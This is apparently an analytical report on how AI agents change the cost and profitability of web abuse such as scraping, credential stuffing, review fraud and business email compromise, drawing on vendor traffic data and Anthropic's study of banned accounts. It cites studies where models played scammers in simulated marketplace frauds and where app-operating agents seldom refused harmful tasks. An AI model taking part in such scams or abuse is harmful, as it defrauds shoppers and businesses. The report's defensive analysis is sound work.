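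The charge turns the scripted bulk job's $1,900 profit into a $100 loss, but it reduces the agent's $1,800 profit from the payment-request job by only $2. Small charges per attempt therefore stop high-volume abuse but have little effect on abuse that needs judgment. To make the payment-request job unprofitable, the charge would have to reach $1.80 an attempt, which few honest visitors would accept.

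A better approach to the judgment job is to lower p, the success rate. Suppose the swindler's requests must pass two independent checks, and each stops 70% of the requests that would otherwise succeed. The success rate falls from 1% to 0.09%, and the agent's profit of $1,800 becomes a loss of $20. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) works out a general version for network break-ins. If an attacker has to get past ten defenses and each fails 43% of the time, the chance of a breach in five independent attempts is about one in a thousand. Each additional defense of the same quality lets the defender face more than twice as many attempts at the same risk.

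Lohn's result depends on attempts being independent. If an attacker learns how to beat a defense and can keep beating it, the attempts needed rise only in proportion to the number of defenses, so the defender also needs some chance of catching the attacker. In Lohn's example, 15 defenses that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at each attempt, keep the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through below 5%. A shop can't copy this directly, since honest customers would have to pass all 15 checks too. But a shop can survive some successful abuse, whereas Lohn counts a single breach as failure.

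### What an agent costs now

In published tests, running the model for a web task costs from under a cent to more than ten dollars, depending on the model, the length of the task and how the agent reads the page.

The widest recent comparison is *Best model for browser agents* (2026) from Browser Use, a company that makes software for browser agents. It covers 180 long tasks on live websites. The cheapest setting cost 1.3 cents a task and scored 36 out of 100. The best scored 81 and cost $1.92 a task. The most expensive cost $10.77 and scored no higher. Browser Use's own agent scored 73 for 11 cents. The company has an interest in that result, but a DeepSeek model did about as well in the same test, scoring 74 for 12 cents. These costs exclude running the browser.

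Short tasks cost less. In nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) of 49 tasks on eight sites, the median cost was between 2 and 11 cents for agents that worked from the page. When the site gave agents direct tools, so they didn't have to read pages, the median fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 cents.

Failed tasks cost money too. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, ran agents on 300 tasks across 20 copies of everyday web applications. The five runs with published costs ranged from $166 to about $800, or $0.55 to $2.67 a task. The cheapest tied for the best success rate, 62.3%, so it cost about 89 cents per completed task. Smaller models that anyone can download lower the cost, which *WebChallenger* (2026) estimates at about 3 cents a task for an agent built on them.

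Of the two invented figures, the two cents for bulk work is therefore near the bottom of the measured range, and the 20 cents for judgment is well inside it. Even the lowest median, 0.4 cents, is twice what an average attempt in the bulk job earns.

Direct comparisons with the alternatives are rarer. *TraceScope* (2026) describes a defender's agent that opens suspicious links and decides whether they are phishing. Its median cost was 24 cents a link, compared with about $1.33 for a human analyst, assuming two minutes' work at $40 an hour. Carlini and colleagues compared language models with conventional software for finding passwords and card numbers in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. The software cost $1.50, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

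The more expensive method can still be better value. Carlini and colleagues' model found more than 600 passwords, while the software found about 300, and the model raised fewer false alarms. They estimated that the model was worth using if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Where a script does the job badly, an agent can make up for a higher cost per attempt by succeeding more often (a higher p).

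### Victims who were not worth the trouble

In business email compromise, a real fraud that resembles the invented judgment job, a criminal poses as someone's superior and asks for an urgent payment. It has no OAT number because it doesn't misuse a website, but a breakdown by security researchers shows where AI would cut the cost.

In *Describing attacks with crime script analysis* (2026), Martin Lee of Cisco Talos, a security research group, applies crime-script analysis, a method from mid-1990s criminology, to attacks. The analyst tells a crime as a story in ordinary language, listing the actions, decisions and circumstances each step requires, and then looks for steps where someone could interrupt it.

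The first four steps in Lee's script are preparation, such as choosing a victim and working out whom to impersonate. Doing this by hand takes time, so criminals have mostly reserved the fraud for larger businesses. Lee argues that AI can automate all four steps and also write the personalised message. Criminals could then profit from taking smaller sums from many more victims, because c in the formula would fall far enough to make a low v worthwhile.

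Lee became interested after someone tried to defraud the small community sports club he belongs to. The sum was modest, and the treasurer grew suspicious because the email's tone was slightly off. One failed attempt doesn't establish that AI did the research, or that such attempts have become common. Lee's argument is about cost, but he gives no figures. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion from its own cases, arguing that greater autonomy cuts an attacker's costs, leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, and makes "previously marginal targets viable".

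Lee also uses the script to identify defences, and thinks the best place to interrupt the fraud is delivery, where email providers can slow or block an account that suddenly sends a lot of mail. Firms can verify purchase orders and delay payments, and AI developers can watch for repeated patterns of research and message writing. Lee also suggests planting fake organisations for the criminals' agents to find, so that defenders can block anyone who writes to them.

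Decoys also waste an abuser's money, as Herley had suggested with phantom bank accounts. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulated scammers who met a mixture of real targets and agents posing as targets. The scammers lost money once about 58% of the targets were decoys. The threshold depends on how much a scammer earns and spends, and in the invented payment-request job, 90% of the firms would have to be fake before the agent lost money. Defenders would struggle to reach either share across a whole economy, but they might manage it in a place they control, such as a shop's own list of accounts.

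### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula treats v as money the thief already has, but a thief still has to turn a stolen password into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need money mules, people who receive the stolen funds and send them on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley says a mule can be used only once or twice, and concludes that the shortage of mules limits the password-stealing business more than the supply of passwords does. An agent that steals ten times as many passwords may therefore earn its owner little extra money. In Anthropic's cases, people still did much of the work of turning access into money.

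The formula also omits the risk of arrest. That risk probably rises with N, since an attack on millions of people is hard to hide. It may deter someone with a salary and a reputation more than a gang in a country that rarely extradites. An abuser who takes the risk seriously needs to expect earnings well above break-even.

Model prices have also been falling fast. Browser Use reported in December 2025 that the cost of a simple browsing task had dropped from 39.2 cents to 1.9 cents in a year. If it fell another tenfold, to about 0.2 cents, the agent would break even on the hypothetical bulk job. Abusers would still have no reason to use an agent where a script works, because the script would be 20 times cheaper.

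In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) asked ten models to play the seller in a simulated online-marketplace scam, each against a buyer played by the same model. One model refused every time, and eight took part in almost every conversation. The simulated buyers paid in 61% of all conversations, and running the models for both roles cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Real people may be harder to fool, and a real scammer would also need a marketplace account that moderators don't delete and a way to move the money.

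Refusals may be rarer still for abuse that looks like ordinary use of a website, such as buying shoes. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps. Openly available models almost never refused harmful tasks. Commercial models varied, and mostly missed tasks whose harmful purpose lay behind an ordinary-looking action.

An abuser may not pay for the model. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give other customers access to a paid service. If c is zero, the abuser would earn $2,000 on the invented bulk job using the agent, slightly more than with the script. The owner of the keys would be billed the $20,000 and would probably notice.

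## What traffic logs and banned accounts show

Calculations can show which abuses agents would make profitable, but only records of behaviour can show whether abusers have started using them. Two kinds of company keep such records. Bot-protection firms log requests to their customers' websites, so they know what a visitor did but must infer what kind of program it was. Firms that run language models know what a user asked for but seldom find out what happened on any website afterwards.

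### Traffic to protected sites

The broadest recent count is the *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) from DataDome, which sells bot management. It covers more than 75,000 customer sites from July 2025 to June 2026. Over that period, traffic from malicious bots rose by about 124%, and traffic from AI agents and AI crawlers rose by 82.3%. Human traffic grew by 13.2% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*), and bots and AI agents together sent about 26.5% of all requests.

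Scraping accounts for most of the 124% increase. It made up 70.9% of malicious traffic and grew by 185.2%. If DataDome measured both increases over the same period, everything else it counts as malicious grew by less than 50%. Among those other abuses, the median daily volume of scalping nearly quadrupled, fake account creation rose by 34.5%, and credential stuffing ended the year at about the level where it began. DataDome tentatively attributes the growth in scraping to resellers and AI applications that want web pages in bulk. If so, AI would be driving the abuse through demand for data, while ordinary scripts did the copying. In a sample of the malicious traffic, 49% came from simple bots that made no attempt to hide.

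The AI traffic that DataDome counts is also mostly crawling. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second. Two Meta crawlers sent 49.7% of these requests. The total was about double the first-quarter figure of 12.2 billion, which DataDome gives in *AI Agent Traffic Surged 45% in Q2* (2026).

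A crawler that collects pages for training or search isn't strictly an agent. DataDome's "agentic browser" category comes closer. Requests in that category rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, still less than 1% of an average month's AI traffic that quarter. A third of September's requests came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta made fully available only on 22 September. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises HUMAN Security's data for 2025, when AI-driven traffic nearly tripled. Traffic from agents grew much faster but remained a tiny percentage.

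Muse's traffic gives an early idea of what a mass-market agent does on other people's websites. Its requests rose and fell through the day as its users' activity would, whereas crawlers usually run on a schedule. In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests went to sensitive pages, which include logins, payments, shopping baskets and forms. Forms received 81% of those requests, about eight times as many as login pages.

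### Eight times as many login visits

DataDome's most alarming-sounding finding is that AI bots' monthly requests to login pages rose from 11.9 million to 99.7 million between January and June 2026. Averaged over 75,000 sites, that is a rise from about five requests a day per site to about 44. The requests are surely spread less evenly than that, but a single credential-stuffing campaign can send a site far more than 44 login attempts a day.

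DataDome acknowledges that some of the activity may come from legitimate agents. A customer who asks an assistant to check on a shoe order has to let it log in to the shop, and a crawler following links may request the login page without submitting a password. But an agent testing stolen passwords would also request that page, as would an ordinary script falsely identifying itself as a well-known agent.

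The outcome of each login attempt would help to separate these cases. A customer's agent normally logs in to one account with the right password, while a credential stuffer tries thousands of accounts and nearly always fails. If a network published the share of AI logins that succeeded and the number of accounts each visitor tried, those figures would be more useful than the eightfold rise. DataDome's count of credential stuffing stayed flat over the year, but this is only weak evidence against reading the rise as an attack, because the company may have counted password testing by declared agents as AI traffic instead.

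Akamai, which carries web traffic for large companies and sells them security, reported a similar finding and left the same question open. *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AI bots whose identity Akamai had verified were moving from GET requests, which ask for a page, to POST requests, which send something to the site. In a 30-day sample, online shops received 44.8% of the AI bots' POST requests. A POST request can carry a password, a basket or a payment. Zorz asked Akamai which of these was most common, and Akamai replied without specifying.

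### Why the totals disagree

Thales, which owns the security firm Imperva, runs another large network, and its *Bad Bot Report* (2026) puts bots at 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 and malicious bots alone at 40%. CBINEWS's *瑞数信息安全报告洞察，三体共存时代新型安全风险值得警惕* (2026) reports higher figures from the Chinese vendor Ruishu, with conventional bots at 68% of traffic and AI agents driving a further 8% to 12%. Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* (2025) puts AI bots much lower, at 0.27% of all traffic and 0.9% of known bot traffic, which implies that known bots sent about 30% of all traffic.

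| Source | Period | Bots' share of traffic | AI's share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome | July 2025 to June 2026 | 26.5%, AI included | About 5% at most |
| Thales | 2025 | 53% | No figure |
| Akamai | July and August 2025 | About 30% (known bots only) | 0.27% |
| Ruishu, in CBINEWS | Early 2025 to mid-2026 | 68%, agents not included | 8% to 12% |

DataDome's 5% is an upper limit, from 52.7 billion AI requests in a year and a total of more than a trillion.

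Vendors' estimates differ partly because their customers differ. In Thales's data, malicious bots made up 24% of the traffic to law and government sites, 41% to retailers and 62% to telecoms companies. A vendor with many telecoms customers would therefore report a higher overall share than one with many government customers, even if both measured in the same way. No vendor has a fair sample of the web, either, since sites often buy protection because bots are already troubling them. Chang (2026), in *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age*, writes for Thales that two-fifths of all internet traffic is "actively malicious", but the company's data can support that claim only for the traffic it handles.

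Vendors also differ on what makes a bot bad. Akamai points out that a price-comparison site benefits from the same scraper that hurts the retailer, and leaves each business to judge the bots that visit it. A total of bad bots therefore partly reflects customers' preferences. Thales found that customers' own rules blocked 11.9% of AI crawler sessions, while 8.8% triggered Thales's rules for bad bots. A publisher that doesn't want its articles in a training set can add to the number of blocked requests.

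Thales's best-known figure is that AI-driven bot attacks rose 12.5-fold in 2025, from 2 million to 25 million a day. Elsewhere, Thales describes the same numbers as blocked requests, so some of the attacks may be unwelcome crawlers, which made up 85% of the AI traffic it could detect. Thales also says in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots during 2025, so some of the rise is probably due to better labelling. Even at 25 million a day, AI-driven attacks were only about 0.05% of the bot requests that Thales blocked, which totalled 17.2 trillion over the year, or about 47 billion a day.

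Agents that pass as ordinary browsers distort every count by an unknown amount. Akamai recognises AI bots by their declared names and other technical traces. Thales warns that it counts only declared or detectable AI, and that attackers can run their own models without declaring them. Muse is comparatively easy to spot because 99.3% of its sampled requests came from cloud infrastructure rather than a home connection. An agent running in its user's own browser can't be spotted this way. Ruishu estimates that about 80% of agent visits carry no correct identification, so it must recognise most agents by their behaviour. This may largely explain why its AI share is at least 30 times Akamai's, though Ruishu's period also runs later, and behavioural detection may mistake some ordinary bots for agents.

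A bot usually gives its name in the user-agent string, a line of text that any program can copy. According to DataDome's *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026), 80% of AI agents rely on that line instead of something a site can verify. A count of named agents therefore misses agents that hide their identity and includes some programs that falsely use an agent's name.

Even a perfect count of AI's share of requests would be a poor guide to its share of the harm. A crawler copying the shoe shop's whole catalogue might send 50,000 requests in a night, while an agent writing one convincing false review might send 30. Agents look most profitable to abusers in work that needs judgment on each target, and that work generates the least traffic.

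A single large campaign can also move a yearly total. Akamai's detections of bots that imitate browsers on commerce sites peaked at more than 750 billion in April 2025, and the company traced the surge to one attempt to steal customers' logins from North American travel companies. Credential stuffing on DataDome's network surged, fell by nearly 90%, and later reached new single-day highs, so an analyst could report either a steep fall or a steep rise depending on which months they compared.

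### How a 300% rise changed in the retelling

Akamai's most quoted figure, a 300% rise, can lose much of its meaning when repeated. In the November 2025 report, it was the growth in AI bot traffic over the past year. That is a fourfold increase, so if total traffic had held steady, AI bots' share of it would have grown from about 0.07% to 0.27%. Akamai's detections of bots of all kinds declined slightly over the first eight months of 2025.

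AI bot activity rose by 300% in 2025, according to Akamai's *Publishing Industry Under Attack* (2026), a press release from April. Akamai (2026), in a blog post looking back on 2025, puts the increase at more than 300% but measures it "since we began tracking it". In September, Muncaster (2026), in *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats*, reported that AI had helped drive a 300% increase in bot traffic. Because that figure isn't limited to AI bots, a reader would think that all bot traffic had quadrupled. In commerce, the industry with the most bots on Akamai's network, total bot activity rose by 19% in 2025, according to Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026).

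The same July 2026 study found that commerce sites received 48% of all AI bot traffic in the second half of 2025. Its press release, Akamai's *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026), contains a worse error, reversing this finding to say that 47.9% of commerce traffic "consists of AI bots".

The study's other numbers show how much the two statements differ. North American retailers received 33 billion AI bot detections in those six months, nearly 16% of the total. That puts the total at a little over 200 billion and commerce's 48% share at about 100 billion. Commerce sites had more than 17 trillion bot detections of all kinds in the full year, or roughly 8.5 trillion in six months. AI bots were thus about 1% of the bot traffic on commerce sites, and a smaller share of all their traffic. Agents in the stricter sense made up less than half a percent of the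 AI bots the study detected in commerce.

Figures like these can look like independent evidence when other sources repeat them. The OECD's *AI-Driven Bot Attacks Surge 12.5x, Dominate Internet Traffic in 2025* (2026) is an entry in its database of AI incidents, with an AI-written summary. The entry's source is the Thales report, and the summary repeats the 12.5-fold rise without the footnote about coverage. Anyone who tallied incidents in that database would be counting a vendor's annual report as an incident.

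### The accounts Anthropic banned

Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts whose users were known to have used a model for malicious work. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. For each account, it summarized what the user had done, extracted the techniques mentioned in the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK.

The 13,873 observations average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, so each observation seems to record that an account used a technique at least once, not how often. If so, the total is not a count of attacks, and a user who tested a million stolen passwords would add one observation of credential stuffing, the same as a user who tested fifty.

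The accounts used the model mostly for preparation. Besides the 69% that used it to develop tools, 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. The four tactics that usually come late in a break-in made up 8.7% of the observations. They include stealing data and moving between machines, for which only 6.5% of accounts used the model. Over the year, use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network the user had already entered rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6% and for tool development by 12%.

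Some users built scripts to manage accounts automatically or to evade fingerprinting, a way for sites to recognise a browser by its technical traits. Credential stuffing was about as common among the highest-risk users as among the lowest. That is consistent with cheap tools already being enough for credential stuffing, though the study doesn't show whether the model made it cheaper or more successful for anyone.

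### A score that adds

About 33% of the accounts in the study scored as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and about 56% did in the second six months. The meaning of this increase depends on how Anthropic built the score.

The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. Anthropic's score adds threat, the model's contribution and impact instead. Guru and colleagues give two cases that multiplication would miss. One is a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack that can spread by itself. The other is a determined criminal with working malware and no known victim. Invented scores from 0 to 10 for each part, with a third user for comparison, show the effect:

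| User | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who builds a spreading attack by accident | 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| Criminal with malware and no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Petty thief with some help and some victims | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 | 15 |

Adding puts the first two users at the top of an investigator's queue, as intended, but it also ranks them above the only user in the table who has hurt anybody. Guru and colleagues accept this trade-off and say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

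A rise in the score could therefore have several causes. Users may have become more malicious, their attacks may have become more damaging, or the model may have done more of the work for much the same people. The last would be uplift in the plain sense and is perhaps the most important of the three. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may also account for some of the increase. If Anthropic's investigators got better at spotting hands-on work inside networks, the banned accounts would look more dangerous even if Claude's users as a whole had not changed. Guru and colleagues argue that detection is not the full explanation, because more users, including some with little skill, were asking for help with live operations. But better detection could have produced some of that shift too.

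The jump from 33% to 56% may also exaggerate how much scores rose. Roughly half the accounts were above the line over the full year, so the line must be near the middle of the scores. Accounts usually cluster there, so a modest rise in everyone's score would push many of them above the line.

To test whether the score simply rewards technical skill, Guru and colleagues removed skill from it and ranked the accounts again. The new ranking correlated with the old at 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the top six accounts kept their places, which suggests that the score does not just reflect skill. Using the model to move between machines was the best single marker of a high score. Accounts that did so averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. That gap is probably partly built into the scoring, like the espionage campaign's score of 100.

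### Who is missing from the sample

Anthropic banned far more accounts than the 832 covered in *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which describes those 832 as a subset with enough detail for a thorough assessment. A user who asked for one script and left would rarely provide that much detail. The sample therefore probably overrepresents heavy users, and its median of 16 techniques may be well above the number a typical misuser used.

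The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught. Someone who split a job into innocent-looking requests may have escaped notice. The sample excludes users of OpenAI's or Google's models and anyone running a downloadable model at home, which abusers who want to avoid detection have the most reason to do. The finding that 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, partly reflects the products Anthropic offers and may not hold for other providers' users.

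For the shoe shop, the main limitation of this data is that Anthropic banned these accounts under the parts of its policy that concern cyber activity. Those parts would not cover a reseller who used an agent to buy two hundred pairs, or a rival who had one write reviews, and ATT&CK has no technique for either. The near-absence of such cases is therefore no evidence that they are rare.

Some of the results also appear in Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study of security breaches. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of the data and extended it to 12 for its own publication. The two reports don't independently confirm each other on these findings, because both rely on one set of accounts selected by Anthropic.

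### Linking an abuse to a model

To decide from records whether agents have made carding cheaper or planted reviews newly feasible, an analyst would need incidents labelled with both the OAT number and whether a model drove the abuse. No public dataset has both labels. Thales reports that 21% of the attacks it stopped in 2025 were automated threats in OWASP's sense, but it doesn't divide them among the 21 OAT numbers. DataDome separates scraping from scalping and credential stuffing, but doesn't separate scripts from agents within each category. Anthropic knows that a model was involved, but classifies the activity under a catalogue made for break-ins. The labels are hard to combine because the model provider doesn't have the shop's order records and the shop doesn't have the abuser's instructions.

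Without that link, statements about cause are interpretation. Thales says that the volume of simple bot attacks rose by more than 230% in 2025 and credits AI with letting people of limited skill run bots. Simple bots' share of all bot attacks fell slightly, from 44% to 42%, so bot attacks as a whole must have more than tripled too. Yet malicious bots' share of traffic rose only from 37% to 40%. These figures can all be true if Thales monitored about three times as much traffic as the year before, or if it counts attacks and traffic in different units. In either case, the 230% rise would not be good evidence of AI's effect.

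The vendors' analysts are more restrained than their headlines and may be the better guide. Thales's report says that AI is speeding up and refining existing forms of automation and "is not creating entirely new attack categories". Akamai wrote in late 2025 that bots that run campaigns and adapt on their own might come, but that it wasn't seeing them widely. Bot activity on commerce sites fell on most weekends in the second half of that year and fell furthest on Christmas Day, which suggests that many bots still run when their operators are at work. These observations are about a year old, which is a long time given how quickly agents have improved.

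DataDome, Thales, Akamai, Ruishu and HUMAN Security sell defenses, so they benefit when website owners are worried. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because finding many dangerous users shows that its investigators are vigilant but also that its product is useful to criminals. These incentives don't make the data false, but they are a reason to give extra weight to findings that don't help the seller, such as DataDome's flat year for credential stuffing or Akamai's 0.27%, and to look for the denominator when a company reports a percentage rise without one.

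The shop can learn more about its own traffic than the published totals show. It knows whether a login worked, whether anyone paid for the basket, and whether the customer later reported that she hadn't placed the order. If it stored those outcomes with whatever name each visitor gave, it could at least compare declared agents with everyone else.

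## Scraping, probing and vulnerability scanning

An abuser needs only to visit a site to carry out five of OWASP's threats. Scraping (OAT-011) copies the site's content, fingerprinting (OAT-004) identifies its software, footprinting (OAT-018) maps its parts, and vulnerability scanning (OAT-014) looks for weaknesses. Denial of service (OAT-015) makes the site unavailable, and too many requests from the other four can do the same by accident. Scripts have done all of this for decades, so an agent matters only where scripts were expensive to maintain or couldn't interpret what they found.

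### What a model adds to a scraper

A scraping script can break without anyone noticing when a shop redesigns its pages. If it copies the price from the third cell of a table, it may start collecting blanks or, worse, the product's weight, until somebody spots the error and fixes the script. A language model can recognise a price wherever it appears on the page.

Suppose a business wants to track prices at 300 small shoe shops, and each shop changes its pages four times a year. If every change breaks a script, the business needs 1,200 repairs a year. At $20 for half an hour of a programmer's time per repair, upkeep costs $24,000 a year. If a model can do each repair for 50 cents, upkeep costs $600. These figures are invented, but they show how data worth $10,000 a year could go from not worth collecting to very profitable.

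A cheap script can fetch the pages and pass them to a model to read, so the model doesn't have to do any browsing. Carlini and colleagues paid at most two hundredths of a cent per email to have a model read the Enron emails. A product page is longer than most emails, but reading a 50,000-page catalogue would still cost tens of dollars at most. The shop's logs would show only scripted traffic, with no sign that a model was involved.

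Agents make more mistakes when they have to find the information themselves. The model that beat conventional software on the Enron emails was given the text, while the best setting in Browser Use's test of long tasks scored 81 out of 100. Copying a catalogue is easier than that test because the pages resemble one another. Still, a price list with a fifth of its entries wrong would be of little use unless the scraper could check it, perhaps by rereading any price that had jumped since the day before.

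Models therefore make scraping cheaper, and probably newly feasible across large numbers of small sites with different layouts. They change little for someone who scrapes one big site, because maintaining a single script already costs little compared with the value of the data.

Language-model agents reduce the work of maintaining a scraper, but copying a 50,000-page catalogue still takes at least 50,000 requests. At a fifth of a cent per request, someone who copies the catalogue every night would pay $100 each time, or $36,500 a year, while a customer who looks at 20 pages would pay four cents. Charging for volume therefore keeps its value as a defense even as redesigning pages to break scrapers becomes less effective.

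### Crawlers, fetchers and covert scrapers

AI companies run crawlers, which collect text in bulk from websites to train models or build search indexes. They also run fetchers, which load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question that the page may answer. OpenAI's GPTBot is a crawler and its ChatGPT-User is a fetcher. Both give their names, so a site can make requests of them. Covert scrapers give no name or a false one.

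Anthropic describes a covert operation by Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of whom were undergraduates. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule, downloading material from websites, including public US military pages, and disguising where their visits came from. A separate process summarised and scored the material. All of it was publicly available, so the model may have helped mainly by reading more of it than the operators could.

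Scraping can also do much more harm than copying a price list. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report used agents to collect about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, through an exposed search function on a political campaign platform. OWASP's definition of scraping covers both cases.

Among bots that identify themselves, traffic is shifting from training crawlers to bots that fetch pages for chatbot answers. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, found that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025 while fetches for chatbot answers rose by about 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare data, shows the shift continuing. Search and user-driven bots made 19% of the requests from OpenAI's three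 main named bots in January 2026 and 48% in November. Training crawlers still sent 67.5% of AI-driven traffic in HUMAN Security's latest annual report, according to Fortune (2026).

AI visits have also grown quickly compared with human ones, although growth slowed during 2025. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) counted one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of that year, one for every 50 by the second quarter and one for every 31 by the end of the year. The data company 51Degrees later reported a much higher figure, with AI bots making up 13% of all web traffic (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). The two firms' figures may differ for the same reasons as the other vendors' totals.

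### Ignoring robots.txt

Since 1994, site owners have been able to publish a text file called robots.txt that lists the pages bots should leave alone. Marro and colleagues note that nothing in it forces a bot to comply. The big search engines have mostly complied anyway, while scrapers that want as much data as possible often ignore it.

About 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified in the first half of 2026 reached pages that European sites had put off limits in robots.txt, according to PPC Land (2026). ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in the file. TollBit had earlier reported that 13.26% of requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters before. The 13.26% and 15% figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one is a share of requests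 by all AI bots and the later one covers only page fetchers. TollBit also has a commercial interest in high numbers, because publishers whose robots.txt files don't work are likely customers for a paywall.

A low count of violations may not mean that a fetcher behaves well. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, Anthropic's fetcher, compared with 26% in North America, so it has fewer rules to break in Europe. More sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher, so it has the most rules to break.

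Companies also disagree about whether these fetchers are breaking a rule. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page, and in December 2025 it removed a commitment to comply from its documentation. Perplexity takes the same view, and Google documents that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt.

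The argument for an exemption is that a browser doesn't consult robots.txt either, and the person could have opened the page themselves. The argument against it is that the person never sees the advertisements or other shoes on the page, and that software may be choosing which pages to open. The argument against seems stronger for a newspaper that depends on advertising than for a shop, which loses little if a chatbot tells a runner the right price. Under OWASP's test for a threat, a line in robots.txt is decent evidence of what behaviour the owner accepts, but the owner still has to show an undesirable effect.

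News publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, including visits by people, according to Rutgers and Wharton research cited by PPC Land. More sites are refusing AI bots nonetheless. SEOmator reports that 21.5% of the robots.txt files Cloudflare scanned on 30 November 2026 disallowed GPTBot, up from 12.8% on 5 October. Part of this rapid rise may come from settings that security companies apply for their customers. Sites also rejected 13% of AI bots' requests outright in November, up from 5.9% in January.

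### When reading becomes an outage

Marro and colleagues point out that even useful tools can overwhelm a website when enough people use them. Small shops are the most exposed because they pay for little spare capacity.

If ten crawlers each copy a shop's 50,000 pages during the same eight-hour night, each sends fewer than two requests a second, a modest rate, but together they send about 17. If the shop's server can build 20 pages a second, about three a second are left for customers, and at busy moments the site will seem to be down. No crawler operator intended this, and none could have seen it from its own logs. Limiting each crawler separately wouldn't help much, so the shop would need a limit on the total capacity that all bots may use.

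There are few measurements from small sites. PPC Land cites data from the hosting company Kinsta showing that AI bots requested cart pages on WordPress sites 3.75 million times in a day. That is about 43 requests a second, which would be negligible spread across thousands of shops but would overwhelm a single small one. Cart pages take more work to serve than product pages because a server usually has to build one for each visitor instead of sending everyone the same stored copy. Montti (2026), in *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?*, describes a 300% surge in automated traffic that costs site owners money and brings no new revenue. Akamai gave the same percentage for AI bots alone, so this may be another retelling of that figure.

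When crawlers take a site down, OWASP still classifies the activity as scraping, with the outage as a side effect. Deliberate denial of service is *little changed*. Flooding a site takes huge numbers of worthless requests, which scripts supply for almost nothing. A million agent visits at 0.4 cents each, the lowest median cost nekuda measured, would cost $4,000. A million scripted requests would cost $100 at the hundredth of a cent assumed for the bulk login job. Accidental outages may well have become more common, but nobody seems to have counted them.

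### Probing a site

Fingerprinting is also *little changed*. A script can often read the name and version number of a web server or shop software from a single reply. The Chinese-speaking group with the thirteen collecting agents also ran AI workflows that looked for ways into foreign government networks, but ordinary probing tools did the fingerprinting. The AI workflows kept the results and used them to widen the next sweep.

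Footprinting takes more understanding. A script can list every address on the shoe shop's site, but it can't recognise that one of them is a returns form that pays refunds, written by the owner's nephew and unlike any other shop's. An agent can read the form and work out its purpose. Anthropic argues that AI has made unfamiliar systems easy for intruders to understand, and that security through obscurity is "no longer viable". Its evidence comes mostly from company networks and cloud systems. *Cheaper* is a reasonable verdict for footprinting, since the same probably holds for a small shop's home-made pages, though this hasn't been measured.

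Probing is also becoming harder to spot. On its first visit to a site, a customer's shopping agent will open menus, try filters and read the help pages, which is roughly what someone mapping the site would do.

### Criminals who scan widely

Some criminals scan large parts of the internet for systems with known weaknesses and break into whichever ones they find. Anthropic says this was common before AI and that AI has increased its scale and severity.

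Its main examples are suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The operator used these and a second stream of stolen developer credentials to gain access in most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed. Another suspected affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

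In a separate case, a Russian-speaking group that had previously robbed hotel-booking platforms attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It found one method that worked and repeated it on all of them, with slight changes each time. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

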